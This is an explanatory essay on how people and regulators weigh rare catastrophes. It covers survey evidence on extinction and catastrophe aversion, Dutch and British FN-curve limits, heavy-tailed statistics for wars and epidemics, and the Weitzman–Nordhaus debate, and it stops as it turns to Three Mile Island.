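Slovic also suggests that compassion starts to weaken with the second victim. In one experiment, people gave more to Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, than after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. But FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2024 attempt to repeat this experiment that found no such effect. Numbing may be common when people judge large numbers, but it depends heavily on the question they are asked. The evidence for a sudden collapse of compassion is weak.

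Numbing seems to conflict with the questionnaire studies, in which people judged hazards riskier if they could kill many at once. Both findings could be true if people react strongly to the idea of a mass disaster but hardly distinguish 1,000 deaths from 100,000. They would then tend to overreact to smaller disasters and underreact to the largest.

### How people judge human extinction

Extinction is the extreme case of a catastrophe that nobody has experienced. To find out how bad people think it would be, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted a method that the philosopher Derek Parfit had proposed. In a series of experiments, participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants (66% to 90%, depending on the group) ranked them in that order, from best to worst.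 The important question is whether the first step, from no deaths to 80%, is worse than the second, from 80% to 100%.

With a world population of 8 billion, the first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion. Parfit thought the second step was worse because it also prevents all future generations from existing, whereas humanity could recover from the first. Someone who counts only the deaths will think the first step is worse.

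Other participants read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and a fourth described that future as extremely good. The table shows the percentage who thought the second step was worse, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

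| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | n/a | n/a |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | n/a | n/a |
| Reminder of the future | 50% | 39% | n/a | n/a |
| Extremely good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The reminder roughly doubled the percentage who thought the second step was worse, which suggests that many people hadn't considered the future before. Overlooking such a large consequence is a factual mistake. But about half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed with Parfit after the reminder. They may have expected the future to be unhappy, or thought that people who never exist lose nothing. The second view is a value judgment that some philosophers share, so these answers are not all evidence of bias. The version with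 an extremely good future doesn't show that the original answers were wrong either, because participants were judging a different future.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely extinction is, which these experiments did not. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within about a century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, compared with 6% in a survey of 80 specialists. If people neglected extinction only because they failed to imagine it, the public's estimates should have been much lower.

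Yet when Americans ranked eight goals for society, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Taken literally, their 5% estimate of the chance of extinction this century implies 400 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Other Americans said the chance would have to be about 30% before preventing extinction should be the top priority.

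Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In the first, they asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, then asked the same about extinction. This lowered the probability they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change their priorities. In the second, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-harm calculations didn't change priorities either, though it lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

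An estimate that falls by more than half after a short lesson can't be very firm. In an earlier survey, only 3.1% of people expected extinction within 100 years. The low ranking may also be reasonable, because how much a government should spend depends on how far the money would reduce the risk, as well as on how large the risk is. Most participants thought society could reduce the risk, but nobody asked them by how much. They may have thought another billion dollars would do more good in hospitals.

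The public can also seem alarmed or complacent depending on the question. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that preventing it should be society's "very highest priority". The median participant wanted to spend 11% of the world's income on prevention and thought the world was already spending 2%.

A catastrophe's rarity therefore doesn't show whether people worry about it too much or too little. Reactor accidents and engineered pandemics that could end humanity are both rare, but people have seen footage only of reactor accidents. Evidence that people overestimate the danger of reactors is no reason to think they overestimate the danger of such a pandemic. Showing that would require an independent estimate of the pandemic's probability, and there are no past cases to base one on.

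## Catastrophe aversion: are a thousand deaths at once worse than a thousand separate deaths?

People who disagree about preventing extinction or a new pandemic may disagree only about how likely those events are. That can't explain a disagreement about hazards A and B, because everyone knows the probabilities and both kill ten people a year on average. Someone might still think B is worse because of its side effects, such as the loss of a hospital. But anyone who sets the side effects aside and still prefers A must think that deaths matter more when they happen together.

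### Giving large accidents extra weight

One way to express this view is a formula for the badness of an event that kills n people:

badness = nᵃ

If a is 1, every death counts the same. If a is greater than 1, each death counts for more in a larger disaster, which is catastrophe aversion. If a is less than 1, each death counts for less in a larger disaster, which Rheinberger and Treich call catastrophe acceptance.

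Suppose a is 1.2. Hazard A causes ten single deaths a year, each with a badness of 1, so it scores 10. Hazard B has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people. Since 1,000 to the power of 1.2 is about 3,981, B scores about 40. On this view, B is about four times as bad as A.

Even an exponent of 1.2 makes one disaster with 1,000 victims as bad as 3,981 separate deaths. A government that used this exponent would let 3,900 people die in separate accidents to prevent 1,000 from dying in one. It would also value rescuing someone from a disaster more than rescuing someone from a separate accident. If 999 people are certain to die in a collapsed building, saving the thousandth reduces the badness by almost 5, while saving the only person in a crashed car reduces it by 1, even though both people would lose the same thing by dying.

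The policy can even make everyone less safe. Suppose hazard B exposes all 100,000 residents of a city equally, giving each a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from it in a given year. The city could replace it with a hazard that kills 30 people a year in separate accidents. The new hazard scores 30 and B scores 40, so the formula ranks it as the lesser harm. But the change would triple every resident's risk of death, so residents who cared only about their own survival would all vote against it.

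Catastrophe aversion resembles a caution that most people find sensible. A homeowner who buys fire insurance accepts a slightly worse average outcome to avoid a terrible one. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, gives the economist's explanation that each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many, so losing everything is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth. This reasoning is harder to apply to deaths, because each victim loses a whole life no matter how many others die.

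Linnerooth-Buyer also distinguishes an aversion to large numbers of deaths from an aversion to sharing a single fate. Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. They could face it independently, like drivers on different roads, or one event could kill all of them or none. Some people prefer the independent risks because they want their fate to depend on themselves. Linnerooth-Buyer thinks this preference, which critics often call irrational, may be easier to defend than valuing lives more when many people die. Because the preference is based on an objection to losing control, it would not justify giving extra weight to a disaster whose victims had as much control as drivers do.

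### Limits on large accidents

Some regulators have built catastrophe aversion into safety rules with FN curves, which are Kaplan and Garrick's curves drawn to show how often accidents kill N or more people. The regulator draws a limit on the same graph. If the limit allows accidents that kill 100 people to happen a tenth as often as accidents that kill 10, all deaths count equally, and a steeper limit is catastrophe-averse.

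The Dutch limit was steeper. A decree on transporting dangerous substances, published in the official gazette, Staatsblad (2013), set values that fall with the square of N, so an accident ten times as large has to be a hundred times as rare. The table compares these values with a limit that gives every death equal weight. The last column assumes that accidents happen as often as the Dutch values allow and kill exactly the number shown.

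| Deaths in one accident | Dutch value, per year | Equal-weight limit, per year | Average deaths a year at the Dutch value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.00001 |

Hazard B would exceed the Dutch value by a factor of a million, while Hazard A would not appear on the graph because it never kills ten people in one accident.

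*Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for Dutch local governments from Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, describes these values as a reference point that municipalities had some freedom to depart from. The binding limit was on the risk to an individual. Nobody could build a home where a person's yearly risk of dying in such an accident was above one in a million.

The Dutch government later decided that officials and citizens found the curves hard to relate to. Under a law in force since January 1, 2024, according to Gemeenteblad (2026), planners instead use "attention areas", where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. In the version that Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving described in 2020, the edge of each area depended on the farthest-reaching accident with a yearly chance above one in a billion. An accident expected once in 100 million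 years could therefore produce the same area as one expected once in 1,000 years. The individual limit still depends on probability, but the areas mostly show how bad an accident could be.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposes a simpler criterion for major industrial sites. The risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit is based on ministers' judgment that the risk from a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, was just tolerable after improvements. It therefore reflects a political decision about one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam. HSE later estimated that about 50 of the country's roughly 1,400 major hazard installations exceeded the limit.

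A single point on the graph can't show whether a regulator is catastrophe-averse, because that depends on how the limit changes with the number of deaths. The British criterion could instead be meant to catch risks that a limit for individuals misses. HSE's individual limit for members of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of releasing a gas that kills 50 people, and the wind determines which of four neighborhoods it reaches. Each resident's risk is only 1 in 16,000, which is within the limit, but the accident is too likely under the criterion for 50 deaths.

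HSE also gives weight to large accidents when it decides how much a company must spend on safety. Its *COMAH Safety Reports* tells inspectors to consider the possibility of many people "being killed in one go" when they judge whether a precaution's cost is out of proportion to its benefit.

Even someone who accepts catastrophe aversion has reason to object to FN limits. Rheinberger and Treich think these criteria have no good theoretical basis, and they cite a proof by Evans and Verlander that such a limit judges each hazard only by the worst point on its curve. Consider two plants over 10 million years, with the Dutch values as a strict limit:

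| | Accidents killing 100 | Accidents killing 10 | Total deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | 11 | 0 | 1,100 | Fails |
| Plant 2 | 9 | 890 | 9,800 | Passes |

The limit allows 10 accidents that kill 100 or more people and 1,000 that kill 10 or more. Plant 1 fails because it has one large accident too many. Plant 2 stays just below the limit at both points, although it kills almost nine times as many people. Plant 2 is also worse under a strongly catastrophe-averse rule that measures the badness of each accident as the square of the number of deaths.

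### Sharing risks equally can make a disaster more likely

Catastrophe aversion can conflict with fairness. Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that anyone who prefers risks to be shared equally and judges the results by the number of deaths must be willing to accept a greater chance of many deaths.

Suppose a danger will certainly kill Anna and leave Ben unharmed. A government could instead give each of them an independent 50% chance of death. The expected number of deaths is still one, and the new arrangement is fairer, but it introduces a 25% chance that both die. A government sufficiently averse to both dying would leave Anna to die.

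*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, by Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, points out that Keeney's proof assumes independent risks, which limits its relevance to real catastrophes. If Anna and Ben drew lots, each would have an equal chance of dying, and exactly one of them would die. The table gives the possible arrangements, with scores based on an exponent of 1.2.

| Arrangement | Anna's and Ben's risks | Chance that nobody dies | Chance that both die | Score |
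|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna dies | 100% and 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| They draw lots | 50% each | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Each tosses a coin | 50% each | 25% | 25% | 1.07 |
| One coin decides for both | 50% each | 50% | 50% | 1.15 |

Drawing lots avoids the conflict, but governments can rarely arrange for one person's safety to depend on another's death. The situation of people who live near the same reactor is closer to the case in the last row, since one accident threatens them all.

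Some people would prefer the last row. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and have a choice of four planes, one of which they know is defective. If they split up, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four die, but nobody is left to mourn. Each person's risk is the same either way. Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together, whereas a catastrophe-averse government would want to separate them.

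The American president and vice president avoid flying together. If each flight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing, flying separately would nearly double the chance of losing at least one of them, but reduce the chance of losing both from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. This precaution makes sense even without catastrophe aversion, because losing both leaders would harm the whole country.

### What people choose when they know the odds

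In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission observed that the public seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones. Many agencies have since given large accidents extra weight on the ground that society wants it. Rheinberger (2010) tested this claim in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, using choices that involved 1 to 100 deaths, and found that neither lay people nor hazard experts were catastrophe-averse.

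In one of these experiments, about road accidents, the estimated exponent was 0.84, so an accident that killed six people counted for about as much as 4.5 separate deaths. If the same exponent applied to 1,000 deaths, which the experiment did not test, hazard B would score about 3 and hazard A would still score 10.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reached a similar result earlier. They asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), they argued against any formula based only on the number of deaths, partly because accidents are also warnings of trouble to come.

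Rheinberger and Treich reviewed 19 tests of this kind. Thirteen found catastrophe acceptance, three found aversion and three had mixed results. Some of the tests measured something else, which makes the count less decisive. For example, in a 1988 study by Keller and Sarin, 53 people had to distribute a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each person with a 10% risk of death, or give it all to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, since equal doses make the number of deaths slightly less predictable. But the difference is tiny (a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths instead of 2.96), so the choice is evidence about fairness and hardly any evidence about catastrophes.

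The studies that found catastrophe aversion also have problems. In one, people choosing between ways of producing electricity were averse to nuclear disasters, but they focused on how many people an accident would kill rather than its probability. That is closer to probability neglect than to a considered judgment that deaths are worse when they happen together. Another study found strong aversion among French officials, but it had only 22 participants. They were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about their jobs.

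In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked people to compare the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 with an independent 1% risk of death for each member. Of 118 people, 100 preferred the certain death, which rules out two or more deaths. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

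Wording can also reverse the answers, which makes them a poor basis for choosing an exponent. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One would certainly save 200 people, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programs by how many people would die, 78% chose the gamble. In a later study that stated both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain option.

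In the clearest test, researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents would be worse. The majority may have been thinking about who was responsible. In Rheinberger's study, participants explained that the authorities were to blame for repeated small accidents, but that rare large ones were a matter of chance. If the Underground respondents reasoned the same way, their answers also depended on what they believed had gone wrong.

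Most of these questions were hypothetical and involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so the answers reveal little about attitudes to a disaster that kills millions. But they are evidence against the idea that people react strongly to reactors and terrorism because they give extra weight to deaths that happen together. If that were the reason, the preference should still appear when researchers state the probabilities and leave out the frightening details, and it usually doesn't. Mistaken beliefs and the wider damage from disasters are more likely explanations. A regulator could still defend catastrophe aversion on moral grounds, but has little basis for saying that the public demands it.

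### Do sudden deaths cost more years of life?

Bodemer and colleagues defend the stronger reaction to sudden disasters on different grounds. They argue that it is rational because a sudden disaster reduces the population more over time than a chronic harm that kills the same number of people. They measure this in people-years, where one person alive for one year counts as one. When someone dies young, the total falls by the many years they would have lived and by all the years the children they would have had would have lived.

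Their simplest example has 40 people in four age groups of ten, and each young adult has one child. In each period, everyone moves up one age group and the oldest die. A disaster that kills five young adults in period 1 reduces the population to 35, then to 30, where it stays. A disease that kills one young adult in each of periods 1 to 5 also reduces it to 30, but not until period 6. In total, people live 20 fewer people-years after the disaster than with the disease.

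All 20 come from the timing. The disaster's victims die in period 1, while the disease's victims die in period 3 on average. Moving the disaster to other periods changes the result:

| When the disaster happens | Extra people-years lost to the disaster |
|---|---|
| Period 1 | 20 |
| Period 3 | 0 |
| Period 5 | −20 |

If the disaster happens in period 5 instead, the disease is worse, by the same amount as the disaster was before. In this example, five deaths together are no more harmful than five separate deaths at the same average date.

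In the larger simulations, too, the two hazards started at the same time, so the sudden deaths came several years earlier on average. In one set, half of an age group in a population of 160 died, either at once or over ten years. The sudden deaths usually led to a greater loss of people-years, especially when they struck children or young adults, but the difference sometimes reversed for older groups. In a second set, 20% of an age group in the American population of 2010 died. In this set, the sudden deaths led to a greater loss for every age group over the whole century.

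A third set used a standard model of population growth in which 30 of an initial 100 people died. The starting date varied but was always the same for both hazards. For a population with no growth, the sudden deaths led to an average loss of 355 more people-years over a century. Timing accounts for up to 135 of these. If 30 people die at once in one case and three a year die for ten years in the other, the populations differ by 27 people after the first year, 24 after the second and so on. The source of the remaining difference is unclear from the published description.

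An early death is a loss, so a policy that delays deaths does some good, but this doesn't bear on the choice between hazards A and B. B has the same 1% chance every year, so its deaths are as likely to come late as early, and on average come no sooner than A's. The simulations, by contrast, compare a disaster certain to happen now with a chronic harm that is only beginning.

A better argument, from Bodemer and colleagues, is that pandemics, earthquakes and terrorist attacks often kill younger people than heart disease or diabetes does. A count of deaths misses that difference. But a chronic harm that killed mainly children would deserve the same extra concern, so this is a reason to count years of life lost as well as deaths, rather than to fear sudden disasters in particular.

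Simultaneous deaths could do extra damage in a small community. If a village of 100 people lost 60 in one day, the survivors might be unable to bring in the harvest, but the village could replace 60 people who died over the course of a generation. Bodemer and colleagues mention a similar idea about early human groups, and a finding that people's fear peaks at disasters that kill about 100. But their simulations don't include a size below which a group collapses.

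### Why extinction might be a special case

Bodemer and colleagues count the descendants the victims would have had as part of the loss. Parfit's argument about extinction, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), depends on a similar assumption. His original version compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most participants in the later experiments, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war.

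Catastrophe aversion can't explain Parfit's view. With 8 billion people alive, the two wars would kill 7.92 billion and 8 billion. Under the formula with an exponent of 1.2, the second is only about 1.2% worse. He is concerned with the loss of all future generations, which could be enormous because the Earth could remain habitable for at least another billion years. If 100 million people were born each year for just one million of those years, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives.

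Parfit gave two reasons to care about this loss. One is the happiness those people would have had. The other is what they might have achieved in science, art and moral thought, since civilization is only a few thousand years old and may have barely begun. Someone could accept the second reason without believing that a larger population is always better.

The main objection is that people who never exist can't be deprived of anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued that morality is about making people happy and is neutral about creating additional happy people. On this view, the second war is worse mainly because it kills another 80 million people. But the end of humanity could harm people alive now. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what they value, such as the search for a cure for cancer, would lose its point if nobody came after them.

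Narveson's view also has difficulties. Suppose a government policy uses up a resource and makes life much harder 200 years later. The policy also changes who meets whom, so different people are born. If their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. Yet most people think the policy would be wrong. A defender can reply that a government must look after whoever will exist, even though it has no duty to make sure anyone does.

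Adding up future happiness also has problems. Parfit himself showed that it implies a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, a result he called the Repugnant Conclusion. And if the future held more misery than happiness, the same calculation would count in favor of extinction.

The size of the numbers is another problem. If extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives, then reducing its probability by one in a billion is worth 100,000 lives in expectation. A program with almost no chance of making a difference could then take priority over one that would certainly save 50,000 people from air pollution. Some people accept this conclusion, while others think it suggests that expected harm is a poor guide when probabilities are tiny and stakes are enormous.

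Leaving out future generations makes the figures smaller, but they are still very large. Rheinberger and Treich describe Posner's estimate of the cost of human extinction in the year 2100. He assumed a population of 12 billion and a value of $28 million per life, which gives $336 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would have an expected cost of $336 billion. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million per life when Rheinberger and Treich wrote, and Posner chose a higher value to reflect the horror of extinction. His estimate therefore includes a kind of catastrophe aversion, but it excludes the later generations that mattered most to Parfit.

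Parfit's argument justifies giving a disaster extra weight only to the extent that humanity might never recover from it. A war that killed 99% of people would qualify if the survivors might die out or never rebuild. Hazard B would not, because 1,000 deaths would not threaten humanity's future.

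## Heavy tails, irreversible losses and accidents as warnings

Hazards A and B each kill a known average of ten people a year. For a real catastrophe, people have to estimate the average, usually from past deaths. Those deaths can be a poor guide even for someone who counts every death equally. The worst events may be missing from a short record, some losses are permanent, and an accident that kills nobody may show that deadly ones are more likely than people thought.

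### When a few events do most of the harm

Adults' heights cluster around their average, and nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else. Losses from some hazards instead have what statisticians call a heavy tail, meaning that very rare, very large events account for much of the average. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, illustrate this by imagining that Americans' heights had a heavy tail, with about the same average as now. Nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

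The simplest heavy-tailed pattern is the Pareto distribution, or power law:

chance that an event kills at least x people = (m ÷ x)ᵃ

Here m is the size of the smallest event, and a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. This exponent is unrelated to the one for catastrophe aversion. If a is 1.1, events that kill ten times as many people are about 13 times as rare, so they add nearly as much to the average as the smaller events do. If a is 3, they are 1,000 times as rare and add much less.

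*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives a formula for how much of the total the largest events account for. When a is above 1, the worst fraction q of events causes this share of the harm:

share = q^((a − 1) ÷ a)

| Exponent a | Share from the worst 1 in 100 | Share from the worst 1 in 10,000 | Share from the worst 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 43% | 28% |
| 1.4 | 27% | 7% | 2% |
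| 2 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Suppose a new kind of accident has an exponent of 1.1 and always kills at least one person. The average is a ÷ (a − 1), or 11 deaths, but about 93% of accidents kill fewer people than that. An official who studies 100 accidents has a 99% chance of seeing none of the worst 1 in 10,000. Records that include none of these extreme accidents average about 6 deaths per accident, little more than half the true average. The other 1% of records include an accident with more than 4,300 deaths, which by itself raises the average above 43. Like the towns that judged hazard B by 50 years of records, most officials would underestimate the danger and a few would greatly overestimate it.

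### Terrorist attacks, wars and epidemics

Clauset and colleagues looked for this pattern in 9,101 deadly terrorist attacks since 1968. The average attack killed about four people, while the attack on New York on September 11, 2001, killed 2,749. Attacks that killed 12 or more people fitted a power law with an exponent of about 1.4. They concluded that the largest attacks belong to the same pattern as the smaller ones.

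Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how likely an attack as deadly as the one on New York on September 11 had been. They took a list of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and removed the New York attack, which left a bombing in Iraq with about 500 deaths as the largest. They drew thousands of random samples from the list, fitted a curve to the large attacks in each sample, and calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths. The chance was 30% or 35% with two versions of the power law, but only 11% with a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually thins out faster. The data were not enough to determine which curve was right, although Clauset, Young and Gleditsch had earlier rejected the log-normal. For the years 2012 to 2021, the forecast chance of at least one attack that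 deadly ranged from 4% to 94%, depending on the curve and the number of attacks assumed.

Even ranges like these may be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the method on artificial data where the true probability was known. In two of six tests, intervals meant to contain the true probability 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time. In one of those two, the method tended to overestimate how heavy the tail was.

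White (2013), in another comment with the same title, doubts that past frequencies help much in predicting rare human actions. Assassins killed three of the ten American presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster relying on the previous 40 years would have expected five more assassinations in the 20th century, but there was only one. Anyone who judges counterterrorism budgets by the chance of another attack like September 11 therefore has little evidence for estimating that chance.

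Wars vary in size even more than terrorist attacks. Half of the wars between states since 1823 caused fewer than 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused 16.6 million. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and finds that escalation is essential to explaining how wars become so large. From one year to the next, a civil war was about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly. A few such increases in a row can turn a small conflict into an enormous one. Very large civil wars tend to calm down, but wars between states can keep escalating.

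In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and found a Pareto exponent of about 0.65. A Pareto distribution with an exponent below 1 has an infinite average, because larger events don't become rare quickly enough. But no war can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb adjusted the curve to stop at the world's population and calculated the average it implied. The result was 1.9 to 2.9 times the average in the historical record, depending on the minimum war size they included.

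They also reject the claim that the decades since 1945 show a decline in war. Conflicts with at least 5 million casualties have begun 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts happen at random and the risk has not changed, there is about a 52% chance of seeing none for 60 years.

Many of the historical death tolls are little more than guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in 8th-century China, for example, run from 8 to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb found that randomly changing or removing data made little difference to the exponent. A harder problem is that no war in their data killed more than 19% of humanity, so much of their higher average comes from a part of the curve where they have no data.

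Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the same method to 72 epidemics over nearly 2,500 years. Half of the epidemics killed fewer than 76,000 people, but the average death toll was 4.9 million, or 7 million after adjustment. They argue that nobody should compare deaths from epidemics with deaths from car accidents, and that what critics call paranoia about epidemics is responsible risk management.

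*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) found that a log-normal curve could explain the same data. The power law did about as well only for the 21 epidemics that killed more than 350,000 people. Its exponent also depended on which epidemics Corral included, whereas a true power law would give a stable one. Since a log-normal distribution has a finite average, Corral's result weakens the claim that epidemics belong to the most extreme class of hazards. But the historical average is still unreliable. If no epidemic can kill more than the 7.7 billion people alive in 2020, Corral's curve implies an average of roughly 14 million deaths, nearly three times the historical figure.

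By these estimates, allowing for the heavy tail raises the historical average by a factor of about 1.4 to 3, which is a good reason to spend more on preventing pandemics than past deaths alone would justify. Next year's deaths from epidemics are far harder to predict than those on the roads, as Cirillo and Taleb argue, but a government with one budget still has to compare the two, and it can use a range of estimates for epidemics. The argument also doesn't apply to every frightening hazard. Wars and epidemics can keep growing, while an ordinary plane crash can't kill many more people than are on board.

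### Can a tiny chance of ruin justify unlimited spending?

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that ignorance about a hazard can make a tail heavy even when the hazard itself would not. Experience provides little evidence about events far outside it, so a careful forecaster has to consider many possible distributions, including some in which disasters are fairly common.

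Suppose a town has measured its highest flood in each of five years. The average is 3 meters and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.5 meters. If floods follow a bell curve and these two figures are exactly right, the chance of a flood above 5.5 meters in a given year is about 1 in 3.5 million. But five measurements are too few to establish either figure. The standard statistical formula that accounts for this uncertainty, and changes nothing else, puts the chance at about 1 in 190.

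Weitzman applied this reasoning to climate change. In 2009 he estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide had a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C. He based this on 22 published studies and a rough allowance for gases from thawing soils and other natural stores. He called the estimates extremely crude, but thought that economists could not ignore such possibilities.

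He also assumed that the harm from losing a dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Together with a heavy tail, this can make the expected loss infinite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem. The outcome depends on whether the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks. If each step toward ruin is half as likely as the one before but 1.5 times as bad, it adds 0.75 times as much expected harm as the last, and the total never exceeds four times that of the first step. If each step is instead three times as bad, it adds 1.5 times as much as the last, and the total grows without limit.

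William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem can justify unlimited spending. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gives the example of a killer asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumption about poverty, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰. Nordhaus suggests treating total ruin as extremely but not infinitely bad. He also found that past collapses in consumption were not extreme enough to produce an infinite expected loss.

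He also objects that the theorem does not compare policies. If no available measure could stop the worst asteroids, the harm they might do would not help us decide how much to spend on stopping the others.

Weitzman had already dealt with part of this problem by putting a finite price on the end of civilization in his model, much as governments put a value on saving a life. The recommended spending then depends heavily on that price and on probabilities that nobody can measure. He concluded that climate policy is largely insurance against catastrophe, and that an analysis can't be trusted if it leaves out the worst outcomes.

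This conclusion holds despite Nordhaus's objection, but an infinite expected loss doesn't help in setting a budget. The same reasoning would apply to asteroids, pandemics and climate change, and a government can't spend all its money on each of them.

### Losses that nobody can undo

The right response to an extreme risk also depends on what people can learn before it is too late. *Once In A Centillion Years*, a Chicago Policy Review summary of Nordhaus's work, lists society's ability to use new knowledge for prevention among the factors that determine how much to spend. Learning is especially valuable before an irreversible decision.

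Suppose a town is thinking of draining a marsh to create farmland. There is a 50% chance that the marsh protects the town from floods, in which case draining it would cost $40 million overall. Otherwise, draining it would bring in $60 million. The town can act now or wait a year for a survey that will show whether the marsh protects it. Waiting would reduce any gain from the farmland by $5 million.

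value of draining now = 0.5 × $60 million − 0.5 × $40 million = $10 million

value of waiting = 0.5 × $55 million + 0.5 × $0 = $27.5 million

Waiting is worth more because the town will leave the marsh alone if the survey shows that the town needs it. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

That benefit disappears if the town can easily correct a mistake. If it could restore the marsh for $4 million before any flood, draining it now would be worth $28 million, slightly more than waiting. The benefit also disappears if the town would learn nothing from the survey, because it would then make the same choice a year later and lose $5 million.

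Extinction is the clearest case of an irreversible loss, and any useful evidence about it has to come beforehand, from research or from smaller accidents. Delaying a dangerous activity is worth little if no such evidence will arrive during the delay.

Slow harms can also be permanent. A death from air pollution is as irreversible as a death in an explosion. Climate change builds up over decades, and each ton of carbon dioxide adds very little, but Nordhaus mentions the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and the death of the Amazon rainforest as possible points of no return. The irreversibility of a loss is therefore a reason to worry about it, whether it happens in a day or over a century.

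Precautions can be permanent too. When Germany closed its reactors for good, it gave up the chance to run them if it later decided that coal was the greater danger. Keeping them idle but in working order would have preserved that choice, at some cost. Option value can also favor delaying a precaution. If a danger can't cause harm before next year and better evidence will arrive by then, it may be better for a government to wait before spending billions that it can't get back.

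### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of the reactors. Because of misleading instruments, the operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The building around the reactor kept in nearly all the radioactive material. During the crisis, the public heard that a hydrogen bubble could blow the top off the reactor within two days, but no such explosion happened.

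Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, thought that few accidents in American history had cost society as much as Three Mile Island, even though its radiation was unlikely to kill anyone. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation, stronger public opposition to nuclear power and less use of reactors around the world.

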